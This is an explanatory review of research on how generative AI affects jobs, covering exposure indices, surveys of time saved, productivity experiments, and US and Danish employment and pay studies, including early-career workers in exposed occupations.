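Only one occupation, data entry keyer, appears twice across the top-five lists of seven indices. These lists exaggerate the disagreement, because many occupations have almost the same score and a tiny difference can move one in or out of the top five. The indices also concern different technologies. Frey and Osborne had in mind machines that would struggle with creative and social work, so it isn't surprising that their index gives its highest scores to lower-paid jobs than the indices based on language models do.

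Indices that deal with recent AI agree much more closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model exposure score and Felten's index. Felten's and Eloundou's indices both give high scores to business and finance, computing, and education. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compares 11 indices and finds that 62% of the variation between occupations lies along one dimension, roughly how much of the work is mental. A second dimension, which separates jobs where AI helps workers from jobs where it replaces them, accounts for another 15%. The indices therefore mostly agree on which jobs AI is relevant to, but agree less on whether it will replace the workers.

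Agreement between raters is also weaker evidence of accuracy when the raters are similar. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) used a language model to score occupations, with completely different prompts from Eloundou's. Its scores correlated highly with Eloundou's, which the paper presents as validation of the method. But language models learn from much the same text, so they could easily make the same mistakes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that AI ratings may reflect popular narratives about AI rather than how people work.

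Comparing ratings with recorded behaviour is a better test. Mouchel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between β and observed exposure, although part of this is built in, because β determines which tasks can count towards observed exposure. These scores are of little use for predicting the effects of robots. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds that exposure to robotics is negatively correlated with exposure to language models, so a warehouse worker with a β near zero isn't necessarily safe from automation.

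### From a score to a worker's prospects

Scores based on usage logs inherit the gaps in those logs. For example, a lawyer who uses only specialist legal software does not appear in Anthropic's data. ChatGPT's logs have a different problem, since Aguirre notes that most ChatGPT use has nothing to do with work. Representative surveys can provide a check because they also include people who use other products or no AI at all. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a survey that measures how US workers use generative AI in their jobs. However, surveys depend on people remembering and reporting their AI use accurately.

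Task lists describe work as firms organise it today. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that a major technology often changes the whole process, which makes some tasks unnecessary without any machine doing them. For example, AI can't carry paper files between offices, so that task would be rated E0. But if a firm goes digital in order to use AI, nobody needs to carry the files, and the job of a clerk who spent half the day doing so is at risk despite its low exposure score.

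Exposed workers also differ from unexposed workers in ways unrelated to AI. Just before ChatGPT's release, the quarter of US workers with the highest observed exposure earned 47% more on average than those with none, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed workers. A difference-in-differences study of these groups largely compares well-paid office workers with cooks and mechanics, and the two groups' prospects might have diverged even without AI.

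Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not predict employment, because it would not measure demand. One occupation could shrink while another with the same β grows, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Massenkoff and McCrory recall a similar attempt to measure which jobs could move abroad. It identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate.

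If jobs disappear, the harm depends on what the workers can do next. Manning and Aguirre's measure of adaptive capacity combines how well a worker's skills transfer to other occupations with wealth and demographic factors. Two people in equally exposed jobs can have very different prospects if one has savings and skills that many employers want and the other has neither.

The jobs a worker could move to may also be exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mapped US occupations by the work activities they share, which helps predict who can move where. Management, office administration, and business and finance are among the most exposed groups, and they are at the centre of the map, linked to many other occupations. Those links should help workers move if AI affects one of these jobs at a time, but if it affects them all at once, an office clerk may find that the jobs they would naturally move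 to, such as bookkeeping or loan processing, are shrinking too.

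## How is AI changing the work inside jobs?

Exposure scores can't show how much of the working week AI has reached. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, and its companion series, track this with a quarterly online survey of working-age Americans. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the share of US work hours in which people used generative AI (the kind that produces text, code or images) rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Over the same period workers reported saving between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours, according to Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*

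### Measuring use and saved time

Bick and colleagues estimate the hours people spend using AI at work from what they report about the days and hours they worked and how intensively they used AI. The method is imprecise, and in an early report, the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, they could only narrow the share of work hours to between 1.3% and 5.4%. To measure time savings, the survey asks people who used AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. Answers range from less than one hour to more than four, and everyone else counts as saving no time.

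The question gives people no way to report that AI slowed them down, and someone who saved 15 hours gives the same answer as someone who saved five. The question also leaves out time that people lose to their colleagues' AI use, such as an hour spent making sense of a muddled AI-written report.

The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that 39.2% of workers used generative AI for their job in a given week in mid-2026, up from 28.2% in late 2024. If users work average hours, a time saving of 2.2% across all workers means that each user saves about 5.6%, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. In November 2024, Bick and colleagues put the saving per user at 5.4%. Nearly all of the growth in time saved has therefore come from more people using AI, which is surprising given how much the models have improved. Later adopters may have less use for it, or the survey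 answer "more than four hours" may hide large gains among heavy users.

AI use is also spread thinly. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher report that in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that fewer than 3% of job tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Exposure scores explain only about half of the variation in use between workers.

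Estimates of how many firms use AI depend on which firms count as users. The Census Bureau asks a large sample of US employers whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the share at 24.6% in late September 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025. Among firms with at least 250 staff, it was 40.7%, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Earlier Census figures are much lower, partly because the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services. Since November 2025, the question has covered any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

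*Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. But that figure comes from customers of one company, Ramp, who may not be typical of businesses generally. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes Ramp's data. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years.

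### What the experiments found

The best-known early study, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software firm that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 14–15%. Less experienced agents gained 30–35%, while the most skilled gained almost nothing. The assistant predates ChatGPT and only suggested replies, so the study is dated. It is good evidence that AI can pass on experienced workers' know-how, but weak evidence about AI that deals with customers by itself.

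Programmers' output is easy to count, so many later studies concern software. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 developers at three companies. A random subset of the developers received a tool that completes code as they type. Those with the tool finished 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 46%.

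METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in early 2025. It studied 16 experienced developers doing 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust the time savings that workers report in surveys, but it doesn't show that most workers make the same mistake, since few are experts working on large programs they already know.

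METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had been in the original trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither difference is statistically significant. METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though this may also be because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

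One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it. Suppose someone has one task like this and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%, but if the developer holds back the long task, the trial will show no saving. METR now believes that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, and it is redesigning its studies, partly because faster programming could also speed up AI research. The 2025 slowdown was real for those developers and tools, but it is poor evidence about AI in late 2026.

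Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, tested an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. In August 2024, 302 randomly chosen customer-service workers supervised an agent that handled routine chats, while another 345 handled all their chats themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats. The agent shortened the average chat and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but ratings for the routine chats fell substantially. Workers maintained the quality of service when they took over because the agent had reached the limits of its ability. They did worse when the agent had already annoyed the customer, partly because they put in less effort.

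The workers with agents also gave more attention to their other chats. Overall, service became faster and quality did not change materially. The agent was allowed to attempt fewer than 10% of chats, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024. Randomised evidence on current agents is scarce. *Creating AI Coworkers*, a trial at a consulting firm, will run until July 2027.

Most evidence on recent coding agents therefore comes from companies that let developers choose whether to use them. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who adopted agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) than they otherwise would have. These engineers already had other AI tools, so the increase is on top of any gain from those tools.

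*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that set out to double its developers' output in a year. After ten months, the average developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The paper compares developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and attributes a gain of about 46% to AI. The true effect could be smaller, because busy developers may use more AI, or larger, because the comparison excludes any benefit of AI that reached the whole company at once.

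### Why gains on a task shrink

AI reaches only a small part of most people's work. Averaged over all workers, including those who never use AI, the latest survey figures amount to about 2.5 hours of AI-assisted work in a 40-hour week and 53 minutes saved. Without AI, those 2.5 hours of work would have taken 3.4 hours, so people got about 35% more done per hour. For the whole week, the gain is

6.3% of hours × 35% = 2.2%

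Even if AI did this work instantly, the average worker would save only another 2.5 hours. The same limit applies to narrower tasks. Imas describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI cut the number of breast-cancer scan readings by 44%, while doctors found 29% more cancers. A radiologist who spends a tenth of the week reading these scans would still save less than 5% of the week.

If workers turned all of the saved time (2.2% of hours) into output, productivity would rise by about 1.2%, because labour accounts for 53.5% of costs. That is nearly twice the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years. But the gain could easily be smaller, even if workers report their time savings accurately.

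Checking and correcting AI's work takes time, including other people's time. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that AI made people 24.3% more efficient when they used it as a helper, but slowed them by 17.7% when they used it to automate the work, largely because they had to verify and debug the results. Better models have not removed the problem. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a case study published in November 2026, 49% of the answers about what made coding-agent users lose time mentioned wrong or low-quality output, and 21% mentioned the effort of giving the agent instructions and keeping it on track.

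When AI speeds up one stage of a job, the finished work can also be left waiting for the next. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers as they adopted successive AI tools, up to agents that work alone. It matched each developer with a similar one from a year earlier.

| Stage of software production | Output after adopting all the tools (1 before) |
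|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. Some of the extra code may be longer than necessary, but the gain also shrinks at the later stages, where people have to review changes and prepare releases. This is the weak-links pattern that Jones describes for whole economies. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next, half of Acemoglu's value of 0.5. At that elasticity, if writing code made up half the cost of a release, unlimited free code would raise the number of releases by only 26%, compared with 100% at Acemoglu's value. They also find more new apps in the main app stores, but no increase in total use of new apps.

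Firms can sometimes ease these bottlenecks. At the company that tried to double its output, pull requests per reviewer doubled, so the company automated much of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, which is mildly reassuring, although some flaws take longer to show up.

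Finally, workers may keep the time they save. An accountant who finishes a report an hour early and goes for a walk is better off, but the firm produces no more than before. This may be one reason so few executives see an effect on productivity. Other workers fill the time with something new. In Denmark, about 8% of chatbot users report taking on entirely new tasks. Pressure from employers probably also affects how workers use the time. At the company with the doubling target, developers were active on about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

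### How employers are rewriting jobs

At the same company, AI raised output most among managers, by about 86%, probably because people who had written little code could now contribute more. This changes a manager's job without changing its title, so employment figures would not show it. Job adverts can show some of these changes.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million US job adverts, sampled from 188 million posted between January 2021 and June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advert and assess whether generative AI could substantially cut the time those tasks take without lowering quality. Each advert has its own exposure score, so an occupation's exposure can change as employers rewrite its adverts. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered.

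The average can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. To separate these, Wang and colleagues grouped adverts by occupation, industry and seniority. If w is a group's initial share of adverts, x is its initial exposure and Δ marks a change, then

change in average exposure = Σ Δw·x (reallocation) + Σ w·Δx (redesign) + Σ Δw·Δx (interaction)

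Suppose half of all adverts are for analysts, with an exposure of 0.6, and half are for nurses, with an exposure of 0.2, so the average is 0.4. Analysts then drop to 40% of adverts, and employers take some report-writing out of the analyst job, which lowers its exposure to 0.5. The average falls by 0.08, to 0.32. Reallocation lowers it by 0.04 and redesign by 0.05, while the interaction adds back 0.01 because the redesigned job now makes up fewer of the adverts.

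In the real data from the third quarter of 2023, reallocation (advertising a different set of jobs) accounts for 52% of the decline, redesign (changing the tasks within jobs) for 39.5%, and the interaction between them for 8.5%. Among senior jobs, reallocation accounts for 71%. For junior jobs, employers combined the two more.

A study that gives each occupation a fixed exposure score would miss the redesign. It is less clear how much of the change AI caused. Exposure was already changing before ChatGPT appeared, and rising interest rates also changed which jobs firms advertised. The occupational groups are broad, so a shift from one kind of software developer to another within the same group would count as redesign. Employers who started using chatbots to write their adverts could have changed the listed tasks without changing the job. The data also end in June 2025, before Microsoft's engineers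 took up coding agents in large numbers.

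## Has AI reduced total employment or pay?

Most studies of the whole workforce find no loss of jobs or pay that they can attribute to AI. But the best-known American comparison is too imprecise to rule out a large loss. American workers say AI saves them 2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, the country would have about 3.7 million fewer jobs, and the comparison can't rule out a loss on that scale. Two recent papers also find that people in occupations exposed to AI are taking longer to find work.

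### Users and non-users in Denmark

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys of workers to government records of their monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard chose 11 occupations in which chatbots were likely to matter early, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. Because the surveys show who uses AI, Humlum and Vestergaard could compare users with non-users in the same occupation.

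The difference-in-differences estimates of chatbots' effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero, with confidence intervals that rule out average changes of more than 2%. The result is the same for people who use chatbots every day and for people who say they save over an hour a day. No single occupation shows a significant effect, though the intervals for single occupations are wide. Users did earn more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% if it didn't, but these gaps existed before ChatGPT appeared and have not grown since. Among users, 97.7% said that AI had not affected their earnings.

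Everyone in the 2024 survey had a job in one of the 11 occupations that June, so this comparison leaves out anyone who had already lost such a job because of AI. To cover them, Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't. Total hours at the encouraging workplaces changed by no more than 2% relative to the others, and hiring and departures were about the same. People who had worked at the encouraging workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left, worked as much as their counterparts elsewhere.

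People's tasks did change. Among chatbot users, 85% spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. About 18% of users had entirely new tasks where employers promoted AI, compared with 8% where employers did not. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35% checking AI's output or keeping its use within the rules, and 26% fitting AI into how the workplace operates. A tenth of the teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, mostly from dealing with their students' use of chatbots.

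Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that firms absorb AI by reorganising tasks before they change pay or staffing. That fits the data, but AI itself creates some of the new work that fills the time it saves. If a teacher saves an hour on lesson plans and spends it looking for AI-written homework, the employer has no gain to share through higher pay and no spare hour to cut.

Chatbot users did change occupation more often. By December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Chatbots may have helped them qualify for better jobs, but people learning a new job also have more reason to use a chatbot, and many people change occupation for higher pay.

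### The mix of jobs in the United States

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, looks for AI's effects in the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. Its researchers explained in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk would shrink. They found that the labour market was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

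The Lab has since repeated the analysis regularly. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between the Lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. The update also found that shifts in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

The Lab also compares exposed occupations with a synthetic group, a weighted blend of other occupations. Researchers choose the weights so that the blend closely tracks the exposed occupations before the event, which usually makes it a fairer comparison than a simple average.

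A stable mix of occupations is good evidence against the sudden collapse of a large occupation, but it is compatible with other kinds of damage. If every occupation lost 3% of its workers, the mix would not change. It would also stay the same if law firms hired experienced lawyers instead of beginners, because both count as lawyers.

### Unemployment and slower hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30% with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group has risen slightly relative to the other, but the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They use unemployment because an unemployed person wants work and hasn't found it, whereas a fall in one occupation's employment may only mean that people have moved to another.

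They estimate that their method would detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would therefore detect what they call a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3% to 6%, but it could easily miss a rise from 3% to 3.5%. Anthropic's page still gave this March 2026 result at the end of October. Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data up to January 2026 and found a relative rise of 0.21 points, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58.

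In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) see more cause for concern in the same household survey. They sort workers by how exposed their occupation's tasks are to AI, using Eloundou's scores, and by AI adoption in their industry, measured as the share of its job adverts that ask for AI skills.

| Group | Share of labour force | Rise in unemployment rate, end of 2022 to May 2026 |
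|---|---|---|
| Exposure of 75–100% | 4% | 1.4 points |
| Exposure of 50–75% | 19% | 0.6 points |
| Exposure below 50% | 77% | 0.4 points |
| High exposure and high adoption | 24% | Just under 1 point |
| Low exposure and low adoption | 43% | 0.4 points |

Layoffs explain little of the difference. Unemployed people from highly exposed jobs became less likely to find work in a given month, while employed people's risk of losing their job changed by similar amounts in all the groups. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) also finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find jobs.

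Slower hiring can raise unemployment even if nobody extra loses a job. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at

u = s / (s + f)

With s at 0.8% and f at 24%, roughly the averages for the most exposed group since 2012, the rate is 3.2%. If f falls to 20%, the rate rises to 3.8%.

These findings are compatible with Massenkoff and McCrory's null result. Ahn and Carollo's high-exposure, high-adoption group is about as large as Anthropic's exposed quarter, and its unemployment rate rose only about half a percentage point more than that of the low-exposure, low-adoption group. Massenkoff and McCrory could not reliably detect a difference that small.

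The one-point gap between the most exposed workers and those less than 50% exposed concerns only 4% of the labour force. It also depends on how researchers treat people with no recorded occupation, nearly all of whom are new to the labour market. When Ahn and Carollo include them, the rise for the least exposed workers goes from 0.4 to 0.9 points, which would roughly halve the gap. SIEPR's figures, which divide workers into fifths, show no gap.

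Unemployment can also rise among exposed workers relative to unexposed workers without AI. In Meng and Chen's data, it did so by 0.31 points between late 2015 and early 2019. But that period is an imperfect comparison for the years since 2022, because overall unemployment was falling then, and it usually falls fastest among less exposed workers, whose jobs depend more on the state of the economy. Since 2022 unemployment has been rising, so it should have risen most among less exposed workers. It has instead risen more among exposed workers, which Ahn and Carollo reasonably treat as a sign that something specific to exposed jobs has gone wrong.

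Showing that AI is the cause is harder. Ahn and Carollo try to remove the effect of ordinary swings in demand by controlling for the number of vacancies per unemployed person in each occupation. In their data this number barely predicts whether someone finds a job, so the control probably removes little of that effect. Job-finding among workers with high exposure and high adoption also recovered somewhat in early 2026, while AI was improving quickly. Ahn and Carollo suggest it recovered because employers had become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI could do.

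They estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, which excludes the economy's ups and downs, has risen by about 0.2 percentage points since language models arrived, or about 340,000 people. They estimate the long-run trends in job loss and job-finding for each group and put them into the formula above. They describe the uncertainty as considerable, and any other lasting change since 2022 would also affect the trends. In a separate calculation, based on how far workers' chances of finding a job have spread apart, they attribute about 0.14 points to language models.

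Pay is still growing faster for workers more exposed to AI than for other workers, but by less than it used to. Before 2023, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with annual wage growth about 0.8 percentage points faster. Since then, the difference has been about 0.4 points. Anything else that slowed office workers' pay after 2022 would produce the same pattern. Exposed workers also tend to work longer hours, but this difference has shrunk by about eight minutes a week for each standard deviation. From 2025, the most exposed workers became more likely to report that their duties had changed while their employer had not, which resembles what happened in Denmark.

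*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reports a much larger effect on pay. It compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and finds that real wage growth fell by 6.7% where AI use was high, with no detectable effect on employment. For service workers the decline was 24.3%. The paper estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The Danish estimates for customer-support workers and office clerks are close to zero, although they are imprecise and the data end a year earlier. Apollo's result deserves little weight until someone replicates it with records of individual workers' pay.

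### How much the American null results rule out

People cite studies like these for three different claims. The first is that AI has had no effect, meaning that jobs and pay are exactly what they would have been without it, which no sample can establish. The second is that AI has had no detectable effect, which is only a null result, and imprecise studies produce null results more often than precise ones. The third, that AI has had no large effect, is the most useful for policy, but it requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude every effect that would count as large.

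Meng and Chen calculate how large an effect the American comparisons could have missed. For scale, they use a benchmark called full conversion, in which employers turn every hour that workers report saving into lost employment. Over the period of the Yale comparison, workers reported saving about 36 hours for every 100 hours in which they used AI, so the benchmark is 0.36. For an occupation with employment L, they assume that

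change in log L = −q × share of the occupation's hours worked with AI

The number q is how much employment falls per unit of AI time. If people in an occupation use AI for a fifth of their hours, full conversion (a q of 0.36) lowers employment by about 7%. Meng and Chen don't have data on AI hours for each occupation, so they assume those hours are proportional to observed exposure.

They then re-estimated the Yale comparison from the household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment in the more exposed occupations rose by about 1% relative to the less exposed ones, with an interval from -5% to +8%. Full conversion would have produced a relative fall of about 4.5%, which is inside the interval. The table gives the largest q the data allow. The last row uses a similar comparison by the economist Bharat Chandar, with data up to early 2025.

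| Comparison | Largest q the data allow | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Yale Budget Lab, with the 2015–2019 trend removed | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Chandar | 0.45 | 0.35 |

None of the comparisons excludes full conversion, though the interval in the second row only narrowly includes it. Meng and Chen first computed that interval from 499 random resamples of the data, and it seemed to exclude full conversion. With almost two million resamples, it no longer did.

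The calculation depends on several assumptions, which Meng and Chen list:

- Employment responds equally strongly to an hour of AI use in every occupation.
- The mix of occupations within each group stays fixed.
- AI's effects on exposed occupations don't spill over into the others.
- Without AI, employment in the two groups would have moved in parallel.
- The people in the survey of AI hours resemble the people in the employment data.

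Some of these are probably false. For example, if displaced office clerks take jobs in shops, the gap exaggerates the loss. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing the results.

The assumption that AI hours are proportional to exposure also looks doubtful. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, AI hours rise with exposure only about a quarter as steeply as proportionality implies. If the same were true of individual occupations, people in less exposed jobs would also be saving considerable time. Full conversion would then lower employment in the exposed group by only about 1% relative to the others, which the Yale comparison would have almost no chance of detecting. Meng and Chen caution that the pattern across broad groups may not hold within them, but it suggests that the null result is even less informative than their main figures imply.

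Estimates from the official survey of employers also depend heavily on which occupations are compared. Across 686 occupations, those with one standard deviation more exposure to AI grew about 2.7% less between May 2022 and May 2025, and the confidence interval excludes zero. But a gap of about 1.6% had already appeared between 2016 and 2019. When Meng and Chen compare only occupations in the same broad field with similar pay, the recent gap shrinks to 0.7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

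The central estimate in the Yale comparison is a small relative rise in exposed employment, so the calculation is not evidence that jobs have disappeared. But the data can't exclude a 4.5% relative fall, and the comparison therefore supports the claim that AI has had no large effect only if a fall of that size counts as small.

### What the Danish results add

Humlum and Vestergaard provide more informative results because they know who uses AI and compare users with non-users in the same occupation. Danish users save about 3% of their working time, according to the figures Meng and Chen use. If employers had cut each user's hours by the time saved, users would work about 3% less than comparable non-users. The data rule out a fall of more than 2%, so employers did not cut hours by all the time saved, though they could have cut them by half of it.

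The comparison of workplaces, which also covers people who lost their jobs, is less decisive. About 76% of workers use chatbots where the employer only encourages it, compared with 41% where it does nothing. The extra users would save about 1% of a workplace's total hours (35% × 3%). The interval for total hours extends to 2%, so employers could have cut jobs to match all the time saved without Humlum and Vestergaard detecting it.

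The workplace data are more informative if the job cuts fall on young workers. Suppose a workplace has 1,000 staff, 80 of them early in their careers, and ten of those 80 would lose their jobs if all the saved time became job cuts. Their share of staff would fall from 8% to about 7.1%. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point, which corresponds to losing between three and four of the ten. Meng and Chen calculate that at most 34–36% of the saved time could have become lost jobs, assuming that the cuts fell on young workers and that the extra users save as much time as the average user.

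Humlum and Vestergaard's study of chatbots has a serious limitation: its data end in December 2024, before coding agents became common. Since then, AI use at work has grown by about half in the US, and the best models have become far better at completing whole freelance jobs. The Danish result is strong evidence that chatbots had little effect on pay and hours over two years, but weak evidence of what happens when employers can hand whole projects to AI.

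Denmark is a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for other countries. Danish workers use AI about as much as Americans do, and Danish firms can hire and fire almost as cheaply as American ones. But collective agreements set pay for some Danish workers, such as teachers, and the American technology companies that adopted AI agents early may behave differently from Danish firms.

Comparing users with non-users also can't reveal an effect that AI has on both groups. If firms everywhere froze hiring because they expected AI to improve, workplaces that encouraged its use would shrink along with those that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings held steady at 20%.

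An effect can also be large for one group but barely change the total. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. If this age group makes up 8% of workers in those occupations, as early-career workers do in the Danish data, the loss lowers total employment in those occupations by less than 1%. None of these studies of the whole workforce can rule out an effect that small.

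## Are young workers in exposed jobs losing ground?

In the United States, young people are having more trouble getting into occupations where AI could do much of the work. Payroll and government records both show employers hiring fewer young people into these occupations than in 2022. Many who miss out seem to take worse-paid jobs elsewhere, so the unemployment rate reflects little of the harm.

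The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their sample covers firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gives between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They divide the workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and sort occupations into fifths by β, the exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs*. Large firms and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than of the whole economy, and shops and restaurants make up a smaller share.

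The August 2026 version reports six facts:

1. AI has not caused widespread job losses that show up in the data. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in more exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their age group's employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
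3. The gap has widened since the first version of the paper in August 2025.
4. Employers are hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Departures have not increased.
5. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it as a helper, employment is flat or rising.
6. Employment has changed much more than base pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as descriptive rather than as estimates of AI's effect, because the gap shrinks when they account for education, partly predates ChatGPT and is smaller in national surveys.

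### Working out the 19%

The "more exposed" occupations are the top two fifths and the "less exposed" ones are the bottom three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the less exposed ones, so

0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

which is a shortfall of 19%. Growth in the less exposed jobs accounts for nearly half of it. If employment there had stayed level, the same job losses would have produced a gap of 11%.

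In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample had a more exposed job and 43 had a less exposed one. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47. If both groups had shrunk at the same rate, they would have been 56 and 42. The gap therefore amounts to about five in every 100 young workers having a less exposed job instead of a more exposed one. That is a noticeable shift in under four years, but smaller than the 19% figure might suggest.

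Total employment of young workers in the sample also fell, by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11% among 35- to 40-year-olds. Neither youth nor exposure alone explains this difference. Young people in less exposed occupations did about as well as older workers in those occupations, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the more exposed occupations grew by about 10%.

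The table shows how quickly the pattern fades with age. The middle column compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The last column shows how employment changed for each additional standard deviation of automating use of Claude (a typical difference between occupations), holding complementary use and overall use constant.

| Age | Most exposed fifth relative to least exposed fifth | Change per standard deviation of automating use |
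|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18 points | −10% |
| 26–30 | −5 points | −4% |
| 31–34 | −1 point | −2% |
| 35–40 | 0 points | −1% |
| 41–49 | +3 points | −1% |
| 50 and over | −1 point | −1% |

The 95% confidence interval around the −18 runs from about −25 to −11, and no other figure in that column is statistically distinguishable from zero. In the last column, the figures for the two youngest groups are distinguishable from zero. Complementary use has no clear relationship with young people's employment, but employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where such use was common.

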